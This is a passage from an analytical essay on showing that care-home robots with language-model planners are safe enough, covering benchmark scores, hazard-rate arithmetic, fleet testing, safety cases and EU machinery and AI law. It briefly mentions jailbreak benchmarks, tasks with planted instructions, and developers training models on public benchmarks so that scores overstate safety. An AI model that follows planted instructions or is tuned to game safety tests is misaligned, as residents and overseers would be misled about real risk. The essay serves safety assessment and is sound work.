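The launch announcement gave no ASIMOV-Agentic scores. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post from a customer-support software company, repeats Google's figures for two other safety tests. Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 97.9% for following safety instructions and 93.0% for detecting people within a metre, up from 47.2% and 51.1% for its April predecessor, ER 1.6. In November Google added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, several hundred harmful prompts disguised as ordinary requests. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attacks, compared with 82% for ER 2.

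This is rapid progress, but *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* is optimistic in suggesting that closing the remaining gaps would let AI systems meet IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1. If each item in the proximity test stood for one person approaching the robot, a score of 93% would mean missing 7 people in 100. The care-home robot's protective layer is allowed to miss only one dangerous plan in 4,000, a miss rate 280 times lower.

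### From a percentage to a rate per hour

Zhu and colleagues chose their tasks because they were hazardous. Their percentages therefore describe how a model behaves once it is in a hazardous situation. As with the "toasty" baths, the hazard rate also depends on how often such situations arise. It can be written as

hazard rate = *N* × Σ (*q* × *f* × *r*),

where *N* is the number of plans per hour, *q* is the share of plans made in a given kind of situation, *f* is the probability that the planner's plan is dangerous in that situation, and *r* is the share of those dangerous plans that reach a person. The sum runs over all kinds of situation. A benchmark measures only *f*.

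The rate of dangerous plans depends on how often hazardous requests occur as well as on the benchmark score. With Gemini 4 Argon's score of 9.1% and the care-home robot's 20 plans an hour, if one request in 1,000 is as hazardous as a RoboRisk task, the planner makes 20 × 0.001 × 0.091 = 1.8×10⁻³ dangerous plans per hour, or about one in 11,000 plans. If one request in 100,000 is that hazardous, the same score gives 1.8×10⁻⁵ per hour.

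A manufacturer would need records of how often each situation comes up per robot-hour, how people word their requests, what the room looks like, how close anyone is standing, and how often the protective layer or a nurse steps in. The mix of situations matters as much as the total. In RoboRisk, 12 of the 92 simulated tasks contain planted instructions, while a care home probably sees few planted instructions and many hot drinks. Some benchmark harms, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water, are also not hazardous events, because they damage property without exposing anyone to injury. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that results from IS-Bench, a benchmark of household tasks, hold only for its own list of tasks and its simulator or robot.

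Collecting these records in a care home is difficult. Utomo reports that Google requires developers to notify identifiable people and get their consent before they come near a robot running its models. Residents with dementia may be unable to consent, so they could be missing from the data even though they are among those least able to avoid a robot's mistakes.

### The rule of three

A manufacturer can avoid estimating *q*, *f* and *r* separately by running the robots in real care homes and counting hazardous events. Suppose that events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is then exp(−λ*n*). Setting this to 5% gives

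λ = ln(20) ÷ *n* = 2.996 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, a record of *n* event-free hours supports a rate below 3/*n* per hour at 95% confidence, because such a record would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* need not be 95%, since it also depends on what one believed before the test.

The care-home target is 5×10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, so the manufacturer needs 3 ÷ (5×10⁻⁷) = 6 million event-free hours. At 20 plans an hour, that is 120 million independent plans without a hazardous event.

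| Event-free record | Hours | Rate supported at 95% confidence | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten care-home robots for a year | 20,000 | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 300 |
| Agility's total operating hours, if event-free | 65,000 | 4.6×10⁻⁵ | 92 |
| The full fleet for a year | 2 million | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 3 |
| The full fleet for three years | 6 million | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1 |

Agility Robotics has one of the longer records for humanoids, with more than 65,000 hours in nine customer facilities, according to Claims Journal. But its earlier robots had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about working beside people, and the figure in the table is too favorable.

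To be likely to pass the test, a planner also needs a true hazard rate well below the target. If its rate were exactly the target of 5×10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of events in 6 million hours would be three, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. If its rate were ten times lower, the chance of passing would be 74%. If one event occurs, the required test time rises from 6 million hours to about 9.5 million.

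Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that, without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has about even odds of running for another *n* hours without one. After three event-free years, the care-home manufacturer could therefore claim no better than even odds that the next three would also be event-free. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating the failure rate expected of airliners, 10⁻⁹ per hour, by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. They conclude that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates for any critical system, whether or not it uses a language model.

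### Shared errors, new sites and new models

The rule of three is valid only if each hour is independent evidence, and hours in a robot fleet are not fully independent. GPT-6 Astra with LEASH caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, made up of 92 tasks run three times each. If the runs were independent, this would support a harm rate below 1.1% on tasks of that kind. But if a model that handles a task safely once will nearly always do so again, the runs provide only about 92 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper limit rises to 3.3%.

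The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. A manufacturer with 12,000 robots could collect 6 million hours in three summer months without recording any cold nights, when baths are hotter. If a fault affects the whole fleet on the same night, the relevant sample is about 90 nights, which is only enough to show that the fault occurs on fewer than one night in 30.

New sites cause a similar problem. A planner might work well in 50 care homes and fail in the next, where the hoists have a different release lever. The rule of three applies to homes as well as hours, so 50 homes without a failure are compatible with failures in up to 6% of homes. Adding more robots to the same 50 homes would not change that figure. A manufacturer with limited test hours should therefore spread them over many buildings and all seasons.

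Model updates are probably the worst problem. Google's last two releases of Gemini Robotics came 103 days apart. To collect 6 million hours in that time, at 2,000 hours per robot per year, a manufacturer would need more than 10,000 robots, and it would finish on the day the new model came out. The manufacturer could keep using the old model, but it may not have that choice if it rents its planner. Utomo reports that Google scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August, a month after its successor's release and less than five months after its own.

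Discarding all earlier evidence after every update seems too strict, because the new planner may share most of its predecessor's behaviour. The manufacturer can replay every recorded request through the new model and compare the plans. That would catch, for example, a bath that used to be safe and is now too hot. It would not show how residents respond to a planner that talks or moves differently. The improvement from 47.2% to 97.9% between two versions of ER shows how much one update can change, and a later update could make things worse.

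### Simulation and targeted tests

Developers could test planners in simulation, where robots hurt nobody and a computer can run thousands at once. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated tests with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a run with LEASH took about four minutes and cost $0.79. At that price, 120 million runs would cost about $95 million for each version of the planner. That is a lot for a company with 1,000 robots but perhaps not for a large model developer, and prices may fall.

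Someone also has to decide whether each simulated run was safe. At one minute per run, judging 120 million runs by hand would take 2 million working hours. An automatic judge would be much faster, but it must not miss the dangerous plans that the test is meant to find. If it misses the same hazards as the planner, such as a kettle on a blanket, the results will show no failures even when the plans are unsafe.

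A simulator also contains only the hazards its designers included, and models may behave differently outside it. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined simulated tasks involving people. On the physical arm, those two models, as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, never safely completed a task that required moving a cleaver around a hand or handing someone a small knife. Many runs never began the required movement. The models were more cautious in the real world, which is the safer way for a simulation to be wrong. But if behaviour changes that much when a real person is present, a hazard rate measured in simulation cannot simply be assumed to hold for the real robot.

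Targeted testing can find a rare fault in fewer runs. In the earlier bath example, one plan in 50 is for a bath, 1% of bath requests contain the word "toasty", and one in 100 of those produces scalding water. A tester who drew requests at random would need about 1.5 million plans to have a 95% chance of seeing this fault, compared with 300 for a tester who requested only "toasty" baths. The tester can then multiply the measured failure rate by the share of such requests in ordinary use, and use the result to calculate a rate per hour.

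Testing can still miss a request if no tester thinks of its wording, such as the word "toasty". Testers can put an upper limit on how much they have missed by collecting real requests and counting those that fall outside every category they have tested. Suppose that the planner makes a dangerous plan for at most one in 100 of these unfamiliar requests. Unfamiliar requests must then make up less than one in 400,000 of all requests to keep their contribution to the hazard rate below the target. By the rule of three, showing this takes 1.2 million recorded requests with no unfamiliar one among them. The care-home fleet would collect that many in 11 days, without anyone having to get hurt. However, the one-in-100 assumption is weak, because unfamiliar requests are by definition untested. Residents would probably also say something unfamiliar well before the 11 days were over.

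A manufacturer can also divide the target between the planner and the protective layer. The robot meets the target if at most one in 10,000 of the planner's plans is dangerous and the layer misses at most one in 4,000 of those. Showing the planner's rate takes 30,000 representative plans, none of them dangerous. Showing the layer's rate takes 12,000 dangerous plans, all of which the layer stops. Together that is 42,000 tests instead of 120 million.

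This saving depends on where the 12,000 dangerous plans come from. A planner that makes one dangerous plan in 10,000 would have to make 120 million plans to produce them, which is the number the manufacturer was trying to avoid. So the testers must create dangerous plans deliberately, and these must resemble the ones the planner would make in use. If the testers work from the same hazard list as the layer's designers, the layer will do very well, because the test will contain none of the plans it cannot recognise.

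### Prior evidence and staged release

Engineers can certify aircraft without flying them for 115,000 years because they also examine the design and the way it was built, and the confidence they gain reduces the amount of testing they need. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method for combining this confidence with test results, called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults and then see it run for *n* hours without failure, they can expect about another 10*n* hours without failure. To expect 6 million hours of safe operation, the care-home manufacturer would need 600,000 event-free hours, which the fleet would complete in under four months.

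An engineer can read and analyse the design of a relay, or of a short program that closes a valve, and justify 95% confidence that it has no faults. Nobody can reasonably be that confident about a language planner that samples its plans, because it gives almost any plan some small probability. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand machine-learning systems well enough to justify such confidence. They recommend guarding the AI with simpler systems, although they accept that a guard which has to recognise people or objects may need AI as well.

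A weaker kind of prior evidence is the record of an earlier planner. Suppose the previous version ran for 6 million hours without an event and the manufacturer gives those hours 10% of their full weight. The new version then starts with a credit of 600,000 hours and needs another 5.4 million. With a weight of 50%, it needs only 3 million. Making this choice explicit is a good reason to use the Bayesian calculation, but the calculation does not supply the right weight. Manufacturers will tend to prefer a higher weight because it reduces the testing they need to do before selling their robots.

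A manufacturer can also release robots in stages and use experience from each stage as evidence for the next, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new system then needs only enough evidence for its first year, when few copies are in use. If that year requires confidence over 100,000 hours, the tenfold multiplier reduces the necessary testing to 10,000 hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss an objection from Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. He argues that if bootstrapping relies only on tests and accumulating experience, without justified confidence at the start, the first users are test subjects. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users bear more risk even when that confidence exists, but they consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable and later experience reduces it, in line with ALARP.

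The care-home robot does not clearly meet that condition. If 100 robots work for a year without an event, their 200,000 hours support a rate below 1.5×10⁻⁵. For a resident who spends 2,000 hours a year beside a robot, that could still mean a yearly risk of death of 3×10⁻⁴, three times HSE's limit for the public. The actual risk may be far lower, but this record alone is not enough to show that. The manufacturer would have to make the first stage safe in other ways, such as having the robots only carry trays or keeping a nurse beside them.

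The nurse's interventions also provide evidence about the planner. Dangerous plans are much more common than hazardous events, so counting her interventions gives this evidence long before anyone is exposed to harm. But the accident record from this stage reflects the safety of the robot and the nurse together. When the nurse leaves, the manufacturer has to start a new record and estimate how many of her interventions the protective layer would have made in time.

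Finding and repairing faults during operation also helps. In a statistical model by Bishop, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, it makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating after a fault is found. The model suits a mixing valve better than a planner, because replacing a bad valve doesn't change the other valves, while retraining a planner to run cooler baths may also change how it carries soup.

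### Waymo's 270 million miles

A company with enough money and patience can collect direct evidence, as Waymo has with its driverless cars. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

At an average of 30 miles per hour, Waymo's distance takes 9 million hours to drive, or more if city traffic is slower. That is one and a half times the 6 million event-free hours the care-home manufacturer needs. Waymo's hours could include crashes because the company was comparing two crash rates. If comparable drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over this distance, and Waymo, with 82% fewer, would have about 194. Chance would change Waymo's total by only about 14%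 either way, which is too little to explain the difference.

Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries but only indirect evidence about deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate on US roads at a little over 10 per billion miles, so human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo had none in that distance, the rule of three would support only a rate below 11 per billion miles, roughly the same as the human rate. To show directly that its cars had a tenth of the human rate, Waymo would need about 3 billion miles without a fatal accident. Cars with far fewer injury crashes probably also kill fewer people, but this inference assumes that the rare crashes follow the same pattern as the common ones.

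The comparison also comes from Waymo itself, and it depends on choosing human drivers who use similar roads. The record covers past routes and software, so it is weaker evidence about new roads. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Several cars made the same mistake at one closure, and counting miles means treating such shared errors as independent.

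A care-home manufacturer would find it harder to copy Waymo than one would expect from the hours alone. Police reports and insurance claims record road crashes, but they usually don't record a carer running a bath too hot. A care-home robot's work is also more varied than a car's, since it lifts and bathes residents, cooks and hands out pills. If each of ten tasks needed its own 6 million hours, the fleet would take 30 years to accumulate the total of 60 million.

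### Safety cases and outside certifiers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its parts as claims, evidence and argument. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which are divided further until each has a test, an analysis or a measurement behind it.

For the care-home robot, the main claim might be that the rate of hazardous events stays below 5×10⁻⁷ per hour. One branch would cover scalding, with the claims that bathwater always comes through the mixing valve, that the valve fails less often than a stated rate, and that the robot carries no other hot liquid without a lid. The evidence would be plumbing drawings, the valve's failure data and a log of everything the robot has carried. Another branch would cover medicine and the barcode cabinet. Anything the layer cannot recognise would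 need its own branch, so that a reader could easily see how little evidence there was for it.

The main advantage of a safety case over a test score is that it can combine a thousand hours of operation, a relay's failure data and a benchmark, and the manufacturer must state the assumptions that connect them. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together able to prevent accidents. In a safety case, the manufacturer would have to supply evidence that the safeguards do not all fail in the same conditions, for instance that dim corridors do not cause errors in the planner and the person detector at the same time.

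UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, especially self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many topics the case must cover, including machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people around the vehicle, so that developers don't overlook them. Once the product is in use, the developer must keep checking the safety case against measures of safety performance. In a care home, one measure might be how often the robot carries something hot without a lid. If the developer claimed in the safety case that this never happens, two occurrences in a week would show that the claim was false, even if nobody was burned.

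UL 4600 sets no maximum accident rate. The developer chooses the target and argues that the product meets it. Using the standard for a care-home robot would be voluntary, and many of its examples would need replacing because residents with walking frames behave differently from cyclists. But its method would transfer well, and it suits a language planner better than a PFH calculation does, because the safety case can include errors that occur when no part has failed.

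EU machinery law makes some manufacturers use a notified body, and others may hire an outside certifier to satisfy customers or insurers. Much of the certifier's work would be routine, such as checking that the robots run the planner version the manufacturer tested, inspecting the cabinet wiring, recalculating the PFH of the stop, and reading the supplier's terms. Restrictions in those terms could end the assessment early. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's documentation, forbids using the robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare.

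A certifier can also run tests that the manufacturer has not seen. This matters because a developer can train a model on a public benchmark, such as Google's ASIMOV-Agentic, until its score is weak evidence of safety. A secret set of 30,000 representative plans, enough to support a claim of at most one dangerous plan in 10,000, would take ten robots 150 hours each, but no certifier could run 120 million plans.

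*ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because it tests how a model behaves but does not certify a whole system or determine what a robot may do at a particular site. This seems right, since the same planner could be acceptable on a robot that carries trays in a building with wide corridors but unacceptable on one that lifts residents in a building with narrow corridors.

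The most serious objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want the product to pass. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The review also criticised the company that was supposed to provide independent advice. A certifier who depends on the manufacturer for the next contract may make the same assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety cases to withstand deliberate attempts to refute them. Paying a second team for each serious flaw it finds would be one way to encourage such attempts.

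Doubts also add up across a long argument. If the main claim depends on ten smaller claims, each held with 99% confidence, and the doubts are independent, confidence that all ten are true is only about 90%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.5% confidence in each. A safety case with 200 claims can look more convincing than one with ten, but it has more claims that could be wrong.

Supporters can reply that a bare number also rests on assumptions, even if nobody states them. Using the 6 million event-free hours as evidence assumes that events are independent, sites are familiar and the planner is unchanged. An outside certifier could turn those assumptions into conditions by issuing a certificate for one planner version, a fixed list of tasks and a certain type of building. The certificate would lapse when any of these changed, which might be every three or four months with current release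 schedules.

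## Safety components and self-evolving behaviour in machinery law

EU machinery law does not require an outside certificate for most robots with language planners, and it sets no hazard rate for them to meet. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires assessment by a notified body for only six categories of product. A robot can come under two of them, but only if it contains a machine-learning system that carries out a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour". The Regulation does not define that phrase, which could mean only systems that keep learning after sale or any system whose behaviour comes from learning.

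### Essential requirements and who checks them

Under the essential health and safety requirements, a manufacturer must assess a machine's risks, eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise minimise the risks, in the same order of preference as ISO 12100. The requirements do not specify a tolerable accident rate.

Some of the Regulation's requirements seem stricter than any numerical limit. One is that errors in the logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations". A hazardous situation is one in which a person faces a hazard, so the requirement, read literally, allows no hazardous events from planning errors. A planner that samples its outputs cannot meet that limit without protection such as a mixing valve. However, the Regulation accepts that an objective may be unattainable given the state of the art, in which case the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

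The European Union adds in the recitals, the explanatory statements before the articles, that technical and economic considerations count. In practice the requirements are therefore closer to ALARP than to zero risk, but vaguer because they contain no test of gross disproportion. ALARP would probably require the $10,000 sensor that prevents $8,000 of losses, but it is unclear whether the Regulation would.

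Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. If a manufacturer follows one, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, but no others. Following a standard for protective stops, for example, creates no presumption about the temperature of a bath. A manufacturer may choose another solution if it can show in its technical file that the machine still complies.

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts, which include chainsaws, circular saws and vehicle lifts but not robots as such.

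| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A robot with no self-evolving safety system | The manufacturer |
| A person-detecting scanner sold separately (Part B) | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| A self-evolving safety component sold separately (Part A) | A notified body |
| A self-evolving safety system built into a robot (Part A) | A notified body, for that system only |

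A notified body can examine the design and leave the manufacturer to ensure that every machine matches it, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine individually. Individual checks would be impractical for 1,000 robots. In each case the notified body applies the same requirements that a manufacturer would apply if it assessed the robot itself, so the independent check still does not set a tolerable hazard rate.

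The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot sold to a family for housework might therefore be excluded, while the same model sold to a care home would be machinery. A robot intended to compensate for a resident's disability might also count as a medical device, which has its own approval rules.

### Requirements for autonomous machines

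The Regulation sets specific requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and someone must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The task is hard to define when a language model plans the robot's actions. If the manufacturer defines it as "helping residents", almost nothing falls outside it. A fixed menu of 40 tasks would set a real limit but remove much of the robot's flexibility. The Regulation does not specify how narrow the definition must be.

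Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why. A language planner can do this unusually well. For example, it can announce that it is about to run a bath at 45°C, so the resident or a nurse has a chance to object. A vision-language-action model that outputs movements directly has no written plan to announce, so its manufacturer would need to add one and show that the robot follows it.

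If software carries out a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. This requirement covers the system that decides whether to stop the arm, but not a planner that only decides the bath temperature. After a scald, an authority could therefore obtain a complete record from a scanner that wasn't involved in the injury, with no guarantee of any record from the planner. A sensible manufacturer would keep the planner's records as well.

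A robot that drives itself must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both. The care-home robot works where residents live, so it has to detect them. Where relevant, it also needs a supervisory function that lets someone remotely monitor it, stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. If that function is inactive, the robot must not be able to operate. The remote controls may work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly. This requirement is reasonable in a warehouse, but meeting it in a care home could involve putting a camera in the bathroom.

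General machinery requirements also cause difficulties for humanoids. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the energy supply to its motors, which would make a standing humanoid fall. The Regulation also allows an operational stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stop, and a humanoid would have to rely on that provision. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a lost network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Agility's earlier robot fell over when it lost contact with its external safety controller, so it would have failed the requirement on lost connections if anyone had been standing nearby.

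### Model updates and substantial modification

A robot that complies on the day of sale may have a different planner four months later. The Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which has to meet all of these conditions:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
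3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The machine now needs either new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Suppose the manufacturer sends the care-home fleet a planned update that increases its scalding baths from 40 to 80 a year. The update is not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned it. Under the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates, but a manufacturer that foresees a new model may still be unable to predict how it will respond to a vague word such as "toasty".

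Suppose the care home installs a different planner without the manufacturer's involvement. If the new planner moves the arm faster, so that the robot needs another scanner wired into its safety controller, the change is substantial. The care home then takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer and must assess the robot again. If the new planner instead makes the robot hand out the wrong pills twice as often, the care home could solve the problem with a separate barcode cabinet. The cabinet would not alter the robot's safety control system, so the change of planner would probably not be substantial, although it might be more dangerous than the faster arm.

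The definition suits physical alterations, such as a stronger motor that needs a better guard, but not planner updates, which can raise the hazard rate without meeting it. The threshold is lower for a distributor than for a care home. A distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a product in a way that might affect compliance, even if the product needs no new guards.

Planned updates are still subject to some controls. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its robots no longer comply must correct, withdraw or recall them, and must inform the authorities if they present a risk. Without a numerical limit, though, it is hard to say whether 80 scalds a year make the fleet non-compliant if 40 did not. If a notified body has approved the design, the manufacturer must also report changes that may affect compliance, but robots that the manufacturer assessed itself are not subject to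 this outside check.

If a robot manufacturer rents its planner and the supplier changes the model on its own servers without telling the manufacturer, the manufacturer has not planned that particular change. If the change also makes new guards necessary, the model supplier might be the one who has carried out a substantial modification. A manufacturer would do better to fix the model version in the contract and require notice before any change.

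### Does a model that has stopped learning evolve?

A frozen model, whose internal numbers stay fixed after training, is not self-evolving on a narrow reading of the term, because it does not change itself after sale. On a broad reading, it is self-evolving, because its behaviour developed through training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The testing company Intertek (2025) favours the broad reading and argues that the term covers much more than many technologists assume. Testing companies would gain work from that reading, while manufacturers would save money under the narrow one.

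The ordinary meaning of the words supports the narrow reading, since "self-evolving" is an odd description of something that never changes. The Regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to an "intended evolution" of its behaviour after it goes on the market. The legislative history also supports this reading, since an earlier version of the list covered all software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems, and lawmakers replaced it with the present wording.

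Supporters of the broad reading can point to the European Union's reasons for requiring outside assessment, which are the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems. A frozen person detector can have all four characteristics. The recitals exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector may meet the first half of that description but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed it line by line to recognise a resident under a blanket.

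The narrow reading seems to me to fit the text better, but the broad one fits the rule's purpose better. They lead to different results for several common designs.

| What happens to the model after sale | Self-evolving on the narrow reading? | On the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| The manufacturer tests and installs new versions | Probably not | Yes |
| It writes notes about earlier tasks and uses them later | Probably | Yes |
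| It adjusts its internal numbers from experience | Yes | Yes |

Sampling does not make a model self-evolving on the narrow reading, because it changes nothing in the model. But a planner's behaviour can evolve through its notes while the model's weights stay the same, for example if it records that Mrs Jones likes her bath hotter and acts on that note the next week. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the narrow reading should therefore examine the software around the model as well as the model itself.

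Whether a frozen planner counts as self-evolving matters even if it has no safety function. Compulsory assessment by a notified body applies only to systems that carry out safety functions, but the requirements about a defined task and being able to correct the machine at all times apply more widely. On the broad reading, a frozen planner with no safety function would have to meet them, even though no notified body would check it.

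A European Commission guide to the Regulation should eventually help. An editorial group was still drafting the guide in April 2026, covering AI among other subjects, and planned to release it chapter by chapter, according to the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The guide will not be binding, and in a discussion about seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text over an optional interpretation in the guide.

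Notified bodies also coordinate their practice through recommendations for use, each with a question and an agreed answer. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal recommendations for use* (2026), notified bodies apply them as general guidance. In April the coordination group was still updating the whole set for the new Regulation. Until the guide or a court settles what "self-evolving" means, two notified bodies could give a manufacturer different answers about the same detector.

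### Two definitions of a safety component

The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, both use the term "safety component" but define it differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is a part that has a safety function, is sold independently, and would endanger people if it failed. The machine must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A laser scanner meets this definition, but a language planner does not, because it has no safety function and the robot cannot do its job without it.

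Under the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats these conditions as alternatives. The first depends on what the provider intends the system to do, as shown in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A system can meet the second whatever its provider intended, because that condition depends on the effects of a failure or malfunction.

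In the draft's example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if an error could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though efficiency is not a safety function. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because an error would lead to a cold room or a higher bill. The danger must be more than theoretical. The Commission counts incorrect outputs as malfunctions, so a system can malfunction in the legal sense even when every part of it works.

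A planner that can run a scalding bath meets the failure test. If the planner only runs baths and a mixing valve makes every temperature error harmless, it probably doesn't meet it. The test therefore gives manufacturers some incentive to separate protection from the planner. But a real care-home planner would also lift people, carry soup and hand out pills, and it would fall outside the test only if its errors in those tasks were harmless too.

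| Part of the care-home robot | Safety component under the Machinery Regulation? | Under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned person detector, sold separately | Yes | Yes, by purpose |
| The same detector, developed and built in by the robot manufacturer | No, but Part A may still cover it | Yes, by purpose |
| Planner that can cause a scald | No | Yes, by failure |
| Planner that only runs baths through a mixing valve | No | Probably not |

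The draft quotes the AI Act's definition as it stood before an amendment in July 2026. The amendment narrows the purpose test by specifying that a safety function is one intended to prevent or mitigate risks. It also excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or user assistance. But it keeps the failure test and gives it priority over the exclusion, so a robot's planner still meets the definition if its mistakes can hurt someone, even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience.

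### Can a planner avoid outside assessment?

An AI system that is a safety component of a product is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment under its own product law.

1. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation does not list robots as such.
2. Its entries on machine learning cover only systems that carry out safety functions.
3. The planner carries out no safety function, and a conventional scanner provides the protective stop.
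4. The manufacturer may therefore assess the robot itself.
5. A product that needs no third-party assessment does not meet the AI Act's second condition.

So the planner is a safety component in the AI Act's sense but is not high-risk under its product rules. The argument holds on either reading of "self-evolving", since even a planner that learns every day has no safety function here. (The AI Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emotion recognition, so a robot that tries to read residents' moods might become high-risk by that route.)

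This result is defensible if the protective layer covers every serious hazard, because outside assessors should then spend their time on the layer. But to do that, the layer must recognise nearly all dangerous plans. If it cannot recognise 5% of them, the care-home fleet has 200 hazardous events a year, and no notified body has to examine the planner that causes them.

The purpose test also gives manufacturers a perverse incentive to leave out protective features or call them conveniences. A planner that halts the robot when someone comes near adds some protection, even if nobody should depend on it. But if the planner counts as self-evolving, advertising this ability as a safety function could require assessment by a notified body. The evidence of purpose can also be mixed. Google's launch announcement for Gemini Robotics ER 2 promotes the model's ability to halt a humanoid near people,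 while the documentation forbids safety-critical use.

A learned person detector is easier to bring under outside assessment than a planner, but whether it needs that assessment depends on who makes it. Under Part B, a supplier that sells a frozen detector separately needs a notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant, and none yet covers AI. A robot manufacturer that develops the same frozen detector for its own robots sells no separate component, so on the narrow reading it could apparently assess the detector itself, even though residents depend on the detector just as much.

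It is also unclear whether a self-evolving detector would make the planner high-risk. A robot with such a detector would need third-party assessment, which is the condition missing from the argument above. But the Machinery Regulation limits that assessment to the self-evolving safety system, and it would be strange if adding a better detector brought the planner under stricter rules. A manufacturer with both systems should ask for advice before relying on either view.

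The Commission can close the gap without a new law by adding categories to Annex I. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets one of several further conditions. These include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, both of which probably apply to robots with language planners.

Showing a serious risk may be harder. The Commission has to consider the probability and severity of harm, and it draws on accident data from member states. A contractor analysing those data for the Commission had to focus on accidents at work, because the structure of the EU's wider injury database was incompatible with the others. A burn to a nurse would therefore be more likely to appear in the figures than a burn to a resident.

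### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I in July 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws listed in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to products under the laws listed in Section B, and similar requirements must come through the product laws themselves.

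The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the high-risk regime includes risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and incident reporting.

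These rules are unlikely to produce a tolerable hazard rate. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk, but gives no figure for either. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. If the delegated acts keep that duty, a care home could at least compare the declared miss rates of two person detectors.

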